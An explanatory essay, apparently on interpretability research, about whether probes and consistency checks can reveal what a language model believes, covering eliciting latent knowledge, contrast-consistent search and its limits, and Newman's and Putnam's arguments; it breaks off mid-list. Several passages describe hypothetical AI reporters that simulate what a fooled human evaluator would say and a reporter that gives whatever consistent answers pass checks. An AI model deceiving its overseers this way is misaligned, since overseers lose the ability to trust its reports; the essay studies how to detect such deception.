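# Checking the structure of an AI system's internal world model, and what the checks show about its beliefs

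## Structure, content and belief in a neural network

A structural check on a neural network examines how the network's internal states relate to one another. Researchers might test whether the network gives opposite values to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", whether the degrees of confidence they read from it obey the axioms of probability, or whether it builds its representation of a complex scene from reusable parts. They do not need to know whether Paris is in France to do this, so structural checks appeal to anyone who wants to learn what an AI system takes to be true on a question that no human can yet answer. But internal states can pass these checks while tracking something other than the truth, such as what most people would say.

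### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The network has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token position. These vectors are called activations, and they change with the input. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training.

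Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to a running vector, the residual stream, instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ).

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately, taking as input h′_ℓ, the stream after attention's output has been added. At any layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the input's vector and everything earlier components added. Each addition stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, even if none uses it.

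A probe can decode a property from a part of the activation that the network never uses. Suppose a toy network answers "true" or "false" to simple statements, and its activation has only two numbers: (1, 1) for every true statement and (−1, −1) for every false one. Its last layer answers "true" when the second number is positive and ignores the first. A researcher who doesn't know this fits a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation h. A linear probe does this by computing a weighted sum, w·h + b. With w = (1, 0) and b = 0, it sorts true statements from false ones without error, but it uses only the first number. To find out that the network ignores that number, the researcher has to change the activation and check the answer. Changing the activation for "Paris is in France" from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) leaves the answer as "true", while changing it to (1, −1) flips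 the answer to "false".

Real activations have thousands of numbers, many of them correlated, and nothing in the fitting procedure favours the ones that the output depends on. A probe can also succeed by detecting a property that merely correlates with the intended one or, if it is powerful enough, by computing the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. One safeguard against an overly powerful probe is a control task, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels, fits the same kind of probe to those, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones provides very little evidence about the network.

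One kind of intervention, amnesic probing, erases the part of the activation h that lies along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, to see whether the output changes. Activation patching copies part of an activation from one input into the network's processing of another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. A change in the output is evidence that the network uses the altered information, but, as Barez and colleagues point out, no change is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. If the toy network's last layer output "true" whenever either number was positive, erasing the first would not change the output, even though the layer uses both.

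A probe can decode information from a real model that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a true/false probe for a language model and broke it into features with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe often left the model's behaviour unchanged. Choosing features by both their alignment and how active they were flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as choosing by alignment alone. This is one probe in one setting, but it shows that a probe's geometry doesn't reveal what drives the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found that models can also encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their answers. The experimenters asked models whether one thing causes another, then asked again with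 cause and effect swapped, reading both a probe and the model's yes/no answer from a single run.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the resulting claims by the evidence they need. If a probe on one layer predicts when a model will refuse a request, it supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the layer affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They need more evidence to say that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work on a new kind of request.

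### What a state is about, and whether the system believes it

Suppose the interventions show that a language model uses some internal state when it processes "The bridge is closed". Three questions remain, and answering one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether the state has the required structure, for instance whether it takes the opposite value for "The bridge is not closed". The second is what the state is about, which could be the bridge itself or what the local newspaper reports about the bridge. The third is whether the model takes it to be true that the bridge is closed. Philosophers disagree about what fixes the content of a representation, but whichever of them is right, knowing a state's content isn't enough to tell us whether the model believes it.

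Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. A concept is something like *human* or *bridge*. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false. How they are combined matters, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An attitude is the stance a system takes towards a proposition. The same proposition can be the object of a belief, a desire, a supposition made for the sake of argument, or a credence, which is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The attitude matters for safety because an AI system that represents a war as having broken out might hold this as part of its model of the world or have it as a goal.

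The question of attitude is pressing for language models because they entertain much of what they process without asserting it. A model writing dialogue for a character who thinks the Earth is flat has to keep track of that character's opinions. Within the dialogue, "the Earth is flat" counts as true and "the Earth is not flat" as false, and a competent model will keep the character's other remarks about geography consistent with that view. A negation check run on activations from the middle of the dialogue could return a perfect score. Suppositions and fictions obey logic about as well as beliefs do, so structure alone isn't enough to distinguish them from beliefs.

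Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a system has even when they are inactive, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, the activations would carry occurrent attitudes and the weights dispositional ones, so a probe on activations detects only the attitudes that the current input has activated. People dispute whether any of these states should be called "beliefs", partly because many reserve the word for things with minds. Chalmers proposes a broader category of "generalized" attitudes, which includes those of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70, so that research can continue without settling the dispute.

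### Eliciting latent knowledge

Much of the interest in structural checks comes from a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any proposed series of actions. Humans judge the forecast videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos look good to them. Some of those actions might protect the diamond, but others might let a thief take it and leave a fake, or put a picture in front of the lens. The video looks the same either way, but the predictor must somehow have represented any tampering to forecast the video correctly.

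The natural remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal states. Humans can supply correct answers for easy cases, where the video leaves no doubt, but at least two reporters fit those answers perfectly. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers on every easy case, so training scores them equally and does not favor the honest one. Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. More generally, an *evaluation simulator* is a system, or a feature inside one, that tracks what the evaluator would judge true instead of what the system itself takes to be true. ARC describes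 the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

A problem arises earlier if we just ask a language model what it thinks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short account of the problem by the research group EleutherAI, notes that models first learn to continue human text, and that humans often say false things, so the likeliest continuation may not be true. Access to a model's internal states helps in small cases. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) studied a model that gives hints about a secret word while refusing to reveal it, and recovered the word, "dance", from its internal states. They could confirm the result because they already knew the word, whereas nobody has an answer to check against in the diamond example.

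A test of structure looks useful here because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Christiano and colleagues consider one that runs the reporter on many scenarios and looks for patterns that don't fit together, such as two nearly identical break-ins where it reports the tampering only when a person could have spotted it. Such patterns would expose a human simulator that treats each case separately. But they object that training could instead produce a reporter that plays a "look consistent game", giving whatever set of answers passes the checks humans can apply. They suspect that a winning strategy for this game always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They add that this argument is far from conclusive. Keeping up a false story across a huge number of comparisons might take more computation than answering honestly, in which case the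 checks would favour honesty.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

The problem as stated depends on the idea that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, but Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) comes closer to a definition, though of belief. Economists and decision theorists usually measure a person's beliefs by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. A language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money, but researchers can examine its internals in a way they can't examine a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for an internal representation to play the role of belief, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

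*Accuracy* requires that what researchers decode be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right. There is little point in attributing beliefs to a model if having true beliefs contributes nothing to its success. But the standard applies only to settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe can learn to detect any of these, or something cruder, instead of truth. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of one team's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

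*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs be logically consistent, or that decoded credences obey the probability axioms. Two sentences with the same meaning must also be decoded the same way, and the representation must cover logical combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but coherent credences in the two possibilities must sum to 1. Contrast-consistent search, a method that fits a probe without labels, relies on a version of this constraint.

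Herrmann and Levinstein judge coherence too weak on its own because too many other properties satisfy it, such as *true at world w*, *believed by most Westerners* and *true and easily verifiable*. The last two satisfy it only approximately. If 60% of Westerners believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both, so majority opinion can break the rule for "and". If nobody can verify a truth, neither it nor its negation is "true and easily verifiable", which breaks the rule for "not". A demanding enough set of logical combinations might therefore rule out these two properties. No logical test can rule out *true at world w*, where w is any complete and consistent description of a way the world could have been, even one in which Paris is in Peru, because truth according to such a description follows the rules for "not", "and" and "or". Requiring accuracy excludes the worlds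 that put Paris in Peru, but not those that match the actual world on every settled question and differ from it on the open ones, which are the questions a developer wants answered.

*Uniformity* requires that one decoding scheme work across subjects. If a direction in activation space separates true from false statements about cities, and does the same for numbers and plants, researchers have some reason to trust it on a subject where they can't check the answers. A representation that used the same direction but reversed it for certain topics would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein present this as a practical requirement, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that doesn't help anyone trying to read it. The best direction can differ between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities, which they count as weak evidence against uniformity.

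*Use* requires that the model rely on the representation to decide what to output, as one relies on a belief. Their hypothetical example is a prompt about leaving the house in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was relying on the representation in the required way. The general case is harder than this example suggests, because what a belief leads a system to do depends on the system's goals, and true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly.

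Some critics reject the whole project, arguing that a language model only predicts sequences of text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many domains. They leave open whether any language model meets their standards, and say that if none does, talking about language models' beliefs would probably not be very useful.

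### Testing and certifying

To certify something here means to establish a stated claim for a stated range of inputs, with a stated error and stated assumptions. How much a test certifies depends on how its inputs were chosen. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 statements at random and adds a model's credence in each statement to its credence in the negation. She counts a sum below 0.95 or above 1.05 as a violation, and finds none. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% for p = 0.001 and lower for any higher rate. She can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%. This bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests with no violations.

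She has certified a claim about sums of credences. She needs a further argument to show what the model believes, and the four standards indicate roughly how much that argument would have to cover. The bound also holds only for statements drawn independently and in the same way as her sample. Suppose one scenario in 100,000 involves tampering too clever for a person to spot, and a reporter violates the constraint in all of those scenarios and no others. A random sample of 3,000 scenarios has about a 97% chance of including none of them, so the reporter would very probably pass. The bound would be correct, since the reporter's violation rate is below 0.1%. But the SmartVault searches for the actions whose videos look best to people instead of choosing actions at random, and that search could make the rare scenarios common.

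## What logical consistency leaves undetermined

The developer in the last example checked whether a model's credences in a statement and its negation sum to 1. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the same constraint to find a probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed it as a way to read answers to yes–no questions from a model's activations without giving the probe any correct answers to learn from. They argued that truth has a structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share, so searching for that structure should find the truth. We can test part of that argument mathematically by counting how many sets of answers have the structure.

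### How CCS fits a probe

CCS turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair of two texts: x⁺, the question followed by "Yes", and x⁻, the question followed by "No". The researcher runs both through the model and records an activation for each. Exactly one of the texts gives the right answer, but they also differ in their last word. A probe that detected only the last word would give opposite values on every pair without using any information about which answer is right.

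Burns and colleagues try to remove this difference by normalising the activations. They subtract the average activation for the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same separately for the "No" texts. Suppose one number in the activation is 5 for every "Yes" text and 1 for every "No" text. After the subtraction it is 0 for every text, so a probe can't use it. Suppose another number is 3 when the text gives the right answer and 1 when it gives the wrong one. If half the right answers are "Yes", this number averages 2 in both groups, so it becomes 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and a probe can still use it.

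The probe maps a normalised activation φ̃(x) to a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b).

The weighted sum is that of any linear probe, with weights θ, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues intend p(x) as the probability that x is true. Training adjusts θ and b to make a loss as small as possible. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's values on the two members of a pair, the loss for that pair is the sum of two terms:

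consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is 0 when the two values sum to 1, so on its own it would allow a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text. The confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the values is near 0, excludes that probe. It isn't enough on its own either, because it is 0 for a probe that outputs 0 for every text. Burns and colleagues average the loss over all pairs. The examples below sum it instead, which doesn't change which probe has the lowest loss.

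To answer a question, the researcher combines the two values into p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] and checks whether the result is above 0.5. But the loss doesn't determine whether "above 0.5" means "Yes" or "No", because a probe that detects falsehood can achieve the same loss as one that detects truth. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one. This choice uses the labels and prevents any probe from scoring below 50%. Most of their test sets had 400 questions, and at that size, coin-flip answers scored this way would average about 52%.

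### Every yes–no feature reaches the lowest loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about what else has the structure that CCS searches for. The first is that for any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, there is a probe with a loss of exactly zero whose answers match h. The feature might be the right answer, the answer most people would give, or whether the question has an even number of letters.

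To prove this, let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h on each pair. Then 1 − p⁻ = h, so the consistency term is [h − h]² = 0. Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is 0, so the confidence term is 0 as well. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. The combined value is p̃ = ½[h + h] = h, so the probe gives the answers we started with.

A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach this loss. If it outputs 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, each pair has a loss of 0.0001, whichever feature the probe tracks.

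The probe in the proof combines the question's letter count with the last word. It outputs 1 for an even-lettered question followed by "Yes" and for an odd-lettered question followed by "No". Like truth, its output depends on the question and the answer together. A probe that used only whether the letter count was even would fail, because it would give the same value to both members of a pair. If half the questions have an even number of letters, the combined feature also survives normalisation, because its average is the same among the "Yes" texts as among the "No" texts and subtracting the averages does not remove it.

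### Flipping the answers one by one

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to three questions: "Is Lima in Peru?", "Is 91 prime?" and "Are whales fish?" The probe outputs 0.9 for the "Yes" text and 0.1 for the "No" text of each question. For each question, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 and the confidence term is 0.1² = 0.01, so the total loss is 0.03. The probe answers "Yes" to all three questions, which is wrong for 91 (7 × 13) and for whales.

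If we swap the two values on the pair about whales, so that "Yes" gets 0.1 and "No" gets 0.9, the consistency term is (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0, the confidence term is still 0.01, and the total is still 0.03. Swapping the values on any other pair, or on several at once, also leaves the total unchanged. With two possibilities for each of the three questions, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classifiers tie, and only one of them gets all three answers right. For 20 questions, more than a million classifiers tie.

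The values in this example sum to exactly 1. When they don't, flipping a pair can change the original loss. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.3, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.13. Subtracting both values from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.7, with a consistency term of 0.04 but a confidence term of only 0.01. The difference arises because the confidence term counts values near 0 as confident and ignores values near 1. The same quirk means that a probe forced to output one constant for every text does best at 0.4, although there is no reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues correct it by making the term symmetric:

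symmetrised confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

With this version, both the original pair and the flipped one have a loss of 0.05.

Their second theorem uses the symmetrised loss. For any probe p and any list g of yes–no answers to the questions, there is a probe p′ that has exactly the same loss as p and gives the answers in g. p′ has the same values as p on every question where p already gives the answer in g. On the other questions, each of its two values is 1 minus the corresponding value of p.

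We need to check that a replacement leaves both terms unchanged and reverses the answer. The quantity inside the consistency term becomes (1 − p⁺) − p⁻, which is the original quantity with its sign reversed, so its square is the same. The confidence term is the square of the smallest of four numbers, and the replacement only changes their order. The combined value becomes ½[(1 − p⁺) + p⁻] = 1 − p̃, which lies on the other side of 0.5, so the answer reverses. (A question with p̃ at exactly 0.5 is an exception, since flipping has no effect there.)

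A probe's CCS loss gives no information about which of its answers are correct. If a probe has low loss and high accuracy, something other than the loss must explain the accuracy.

### What "and" and "or" add

CCS uses only the rule for negation, which treats truth and falsehood alike. If a set of values obeys v(not A) = 1 − v(A), it still does after we swap every 0 and 1. An obvious remedy is to add the rule for "and", which isn't symmetric in this way. Burns and colleagues describe how to use this difference to tell which side of 0.5 means "true". Suppose a probe puts "Lima is in Peru" and "91 is prime" on opposite sides. One of them must be false, so "Lima is in Peru and 91 is prime" must be false too, and whichever side the probe puts it on is the false side.

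Suppose the values for "Lima is in Peru", "91 is prime" and their conjunction are 1, 0 and 0, as they should be. Swapping every 0 and 1 gives 0, 1 and 1, which makes the conjunction true although one of its parts is false. In general, the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the values of A and B. After the swap it is the larger, which is the rule for "or". Requiring conjunctions to follow the rule for "and" therefore rules out a complete swap, unless every conjunction in the test joins two statements with the same value. This method works only if the model can evaluate conjunctions. Burns and colleagues suggested it as possible in principle but did not use it in their evaluations.

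Conjunctions also restrict partial flips. Suppose the researcher has three independent statements, A, B and C, and their conjunctions, "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". These form six contrast pairs, so 2⁶ = 64 classifiers tie under the CCS loss. Only eight of them satisfy the rule for "and", because the values of A, B and C determine the values of the conjunctions.

But adding more compound sentences will not reduce the eight assignments. Choose any values for A, B and C, then work out the value of each compound sentence from its parts. The result obeys every rule of logic. The same construction works for n logically independent statements, so all 2ⁿ ways of assigning truth values to them remain consistent. In the whale example, flipping "whales are fish" without flipping "whales are fish and Lima is in Peru" is inconsistent, but flipping both is consistent. Each of the 2ⁿ assignments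 corresponds to a different choice of w in the property *true at world w* that Herrmann and Levinstein describe.

When statements are related, far fewer assignments are consistent. The ten statements "The bridge can carry 1 tonne", "The bridge can carry 2 tonnes", and so on up to 10 tonnes have 1,024 possible assignments. A bridge that can carry a heavy load can also carry a lighter one, so only 11 of these are consistent, one for each possible limit in whole tonnes from 0 to 10. But each of the ten statements is still true in some consistent assignments and false in others. The same holds for every statement that is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction, including "The diamond is still in the vault", so logic can't settle whether the diamond is there.

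*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies a general form of this problem, in which a learner sees pairs of items and knows only that one member of each pair has the property in question. It treats the items as dots and joins the two members of each pair with a line. The label of one dot determines the labels of all the dots connected to it, so the learner is missing one bit of information for each separate cluster. Contrast pairs from n unrelated questions form n clusters, which allow 2ⁿ possible labellings. A researcher could join two clusters by adding that "Lima is in Peru" and "91 is prime" have opposite truth values, but she would need to know something about Lima and about 91 to do it.

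### Coherent credences

The probability axioms leave even more undetermined, because a credence can take any value between 0 and 1. Two statements, A and B, allow four possibilities: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Coherence requires the probabilities of these possibilities to be at least 0 and sum to 1, so three of them can vary and the fourth is then fixed. If the credence in A is 0.6 and the credence in B is 0.5, the credence in "A and B" can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and the axioms don't favor any value in that range.

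For n independent statements, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of truth values. The probabilities of these combinations must sum to 1, so coherent credences fill a space of 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions, which is 7 for three statements and 1,023 for ten. The space has 2ⁿ corners, one for each combination. At each corner, that combination has probability 1 and the rest have 0.

A very strict test of coherence might also reject the model's actual beliefs. In an online summary of their work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligent system would have mostly coherent credences. Working out the probabilities implied by a large set of connected claims is at least NP-hard, even approximately, so nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case. A system with limited computing power may therefore have to tolerate some incoherence, while a simpler feature with no bearing on its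 beliefs could pass the test.

The same kind of limit applies to numerical answers. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the height of a mountain in metres and in feet, and checks only whether the two answers agree. The mountain is 3,000 metres high, or about 9,843 feet. A model that gives those figures passes, but so does one that gives 3,100 metres and 10,171 feet. The disagreement between the answers is zero in both cases, so any procedure that uses only the disagreement must produce the same estimate of the error for both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 50 metres in one of them. *Relational Response Fields* (2026) proves a general version of this result, which it calls "consistency blindness", for any set of linear comparisons between answers, including when the procedure uses chance. Comparisons can still expose errors that affect the answers differently, such as a mistake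 in the conversion to feet, but they cannot detect an error that the answers share.

### What labelled statements add

If several assignments pass the consistency checks, the researcher might choose between them using answers she already knows. Suppose she has ten independent labels and a candidate feature unrelated to the truth, such as the letter count. The feature has a one-in-two chance of matching each label, so it matches all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. If she starts with 10,000 unrelated features, about ten will match every label by chance. With 20 labels, the expected number falls to about 0.01. Features that correlate with the truth take more labels to eliminate. One that agrees with it 90% of the time has a 35% chance of matching ten labels, but only about a 0.5% chance of matching 50.

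This calculation doesn't help against an evaluation simulator, which matches every label that the evaluator gets right. However many correct labels are added, the chance that it matches them all is 1. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the simulator fits better, since it matches all 1,000 while a feature that tracks actual correctness matches 980. The problem extends beyond probes. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to make it honest.

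Better evaluators help to some extent. If an expert labels code whose faults a novice would miss, her labels exclude a feature that simulates the novice, but not one that simulates the expert. Logical constraints would also exclude a feature that simulates an evaluator who contradicts herself. But a careful evaluator who has been fooled about the diamond has consistent opinions, so a feature that tracks them fits both her labels and the constraints.

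### Which features a real probe can find

The figure of 2ⁿ is the number of sets of answers, and a language model may not represent most of them. If nothing in the activations reflects the number of letters in a question, a probe that tracks that number on one set of questions will not track it on the next. The best defence of consistency methods is that the approach of Burns and colleagues can work even if things other than truth are consistent under negation in principle, as long as few of the features that models actually have share that property. A researcher could then list the candidates and pick out the right one using a little extra information, as little as three yes–no facts for eight candidates.

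Questions that no human can answer could provide the extra information without labels. On these questions, a feature for what people would say should be near 0.5, while a feature for what a more knowledgeable model believes could be close to 0 or 1. This would distinguish the two features when people know that they don't know the answer, but not in the SmartVault, where a person who sees a convincing fake is confident and wrong.

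Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few candidates. Language models can represent a great many features, and a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, all of which would be roughly consistent. The simulated believers don't have to be human. A capable system that considers what would follow if it were wrong about some claim might represent an agent that agrees with it about everything else, and researchers couldn't use labels on other questions to tell the two apart. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as a conceptual argument and acknowledge that they lack solid empirical evidence. They also find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge they attribute to others. If so, researchers could test for that difference, but they would need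 to check something other than consistency, since both kinds of knowledge could be consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove only that the rival probes exist, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. The probe a researcher gets depends on the inductive biases of the whole procedure, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. These biases vary with the prompt, the model and the training algorithm. The most prominent feature might be the model's knowledge, but in their experiments it was sometimes a random word they had added to the prompt.

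The restriction to linear probes may exclude very little on the questions used for fitting. Suppose each activation has 4,000 numbers and a researcher fits a probe to 600 contrast pairs, the size of most of the training sets that Burns and colleagues used. The probe then has 4,000 adjustable weights to fit 1,200 activations. Unless the activations are related in ways that the normalisation doesn't create, a linear probe can fit any mixture of "Yes" and "No" answers with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. It can't do this while answering "Yes" to everything, because the normalised activations of the "Yes" texts average zero. But an arbitrary fit would do no better than chance on new questions. To generalise, the probe has to use a feature that the model represents in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

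For a rival such as the letter count, the model would need a direction for the combination of the feature with the last word. In the discussion below the online summary, a defender of the results suggested that models may often have such directions. A network that gives separate directions to two yes–no properties and to their combination can compute any function of the two with a weighted sum, which would be useful in later layers. Another participant found it surprising that current models would do this in general, and the defender agreed that the suggestion was speculative. The strength of the theorems in practice depends partly on whether models have these directions, which is a question about representation rather than logic.

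A different way of solving for the probe could make it depend less on the training run. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) argues that the consistency requirement should be relative, and shows that the CCS objective can then be made entirely linear. Finding a probe becomes an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that yields a set of directions instead of a single result that may depend on a random starting point. That would make it easier to list the candidates, as the defence requires. But the calculation can't identify which candidate is the model's belief. It also doesn't determine which end of a direction means "true", because reversing a solution gives another solution.

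Farquhar and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with those who expect linear probes to find knowledge, because nobody has given a theoretical reason why the probes should find knowledge rather than one of the many other features. They list things that would change their minds, including a loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to think it picks out the system's own knowledge, and an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has recovered.

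## Why the right structure does not fix what is represented

Suppose a researcher knew, for every statement a model can represent, whether the model's internal states mark it as true or false. That would solve the problem in the last section, where 2ⁿ sets of answers were consistent with logic. But she might still not know what the model's states are about. The mathematician Max Newman raised the underlying difficulty in 1928, in a dispute about physics.

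### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the physical world only through its effects on us, and that these effects reveal only its structure. On his view, we can know that physical things stand in relations with a certain pattern without knowing what the things or the relations are. Newman replied in the journal *Mind* that this would leave us almost nothing to know. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so given any collection with enough members, we can choose pairs that produce the required pattern. The claim that *some* relation in the world has that pattern therefore tells us only how many things the world contains.

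Three objects are enough to show the problem. Suppose a network has three internal states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and one number in its activations is 1 for s₁, 2 for s₂ and 3 for s₃. A researcher who thinks these states represent Rome, Paris and Oslo finds that the number puts the cities in the right order from south to north. But there are six ways to assign three cities to three states, and each of them matches a familiar relation (the populations are those of the metropolitan areas):

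| s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | A larger number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Paris | Oslo | further north |
| Oslo | Paris | Rome | further south |
| Paris | Oslo | Rome | further east |
| Rome | Oslo | Paris | further west |
| Oslo | Rome | Paris | more people |
| Paris | Rome | Oslo | fewer people |

The network is the same in every row, and nothing about the three numbers favours latitude over population. All six orders match something familiar only by coincidence. With 20 cities there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and very few of them would match a relation we have a name for. Newman's argument doesn't require the relation to have a name, because every order matches some set of pairs.

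Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, explaining that he had never really meant that we know nothing but structure.

### Putnam's argument about reference

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related argument about language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The normal interpretation of a language gives each name an object and each predicate the set of objects it is true of. Any permutation π, a rule that swaps objects around, produces a new interpretation. If a name referred to x, it now refers to π(x), and if a predicate was true of x, it is now true of π(x). "a is P" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the original one, because the same permutation was applied to the object "a" refers to and the objects P is true of. The same holds for relations and for sentences built with "not", "and" or "some". Every sentence keeps its truth value, although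 almost every word may have changed its reference.

In the table's example, "Oslo" refers to Paris, "Paris" to Rome and "Rome" to Oslo, and "is further north than" means *has more people than*. "Oslo is further north than Paris" now means that Paris has more people than Rome, which is true. "Rome is further north than Oslo" now means that Oslo has more people than Paris, which is false, as the sentence is under its ordinary meaning. Someone who saw only which sentences were true couldn't tell the two interpretations apart.

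These interpretations agree only because of how many people live in each city. If Rome outgrew Paris, "Oslo is further north than Paris" would become false on one interpretation and stay true on the other. Putnam's full version removes this difference by using a different permutation for each way the world could be, so that both interpretations give a sentence the same truth value in every possible circumstance. That version is philosophically more radical but less worrying to a developer. If the model's sentence "The diamond is in the vault" is true exactly when the diamond is there, she can rely on it whatever the individual words refer to. She should worry more about an interpretation such as *the camera shows a diamond in the vault*, which agrees with the normal one in every case she can check but differs in others.

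### Matching a network to any algorithm

Interventions alone don't avoid Newman's objection, even though they test what an internal state does and not just whether some correspondence exists. In causal abstraction, a framework that makes such tests precise, an algorithm counts as a correct high-level description of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that passing this test isn't enough unless researchers restrict how they match variables to activations.

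One of their tasks involves four items, split into a left pair and a right pair. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An algorithm for this might store whether the left pair matches, store whether the right pair matches, and compare the two. On the input A A B C, only the left pair matches, so the algorithm answers "no". An *interchange intervention* runs the algorithm on A A B C but gives the left-pair variable the value it has on D E F F, where the left pair doesn't match. Both variables now record no match, so the algorithm answers "yes".

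To do the same to a network, the researcher runs it on D E F F and copies the part of the activation that she thinks holds the left-pair result. She patches that part into the run on A A B C and checks whether the network answers "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The relevant part may not be a set of individual neurons, so researchers first use a reversible alignment map φ to express the activation h in new coordinates. They compute φ(h) for both runs, copy the chosen coordinates from one to the other, and apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation. The network's later layers then run as usual. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's.

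The theorem of Sutter and colleagues has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this, if we ignore rounding.
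- At every layer, for each possible output, there is some activation that would make the network produce it.
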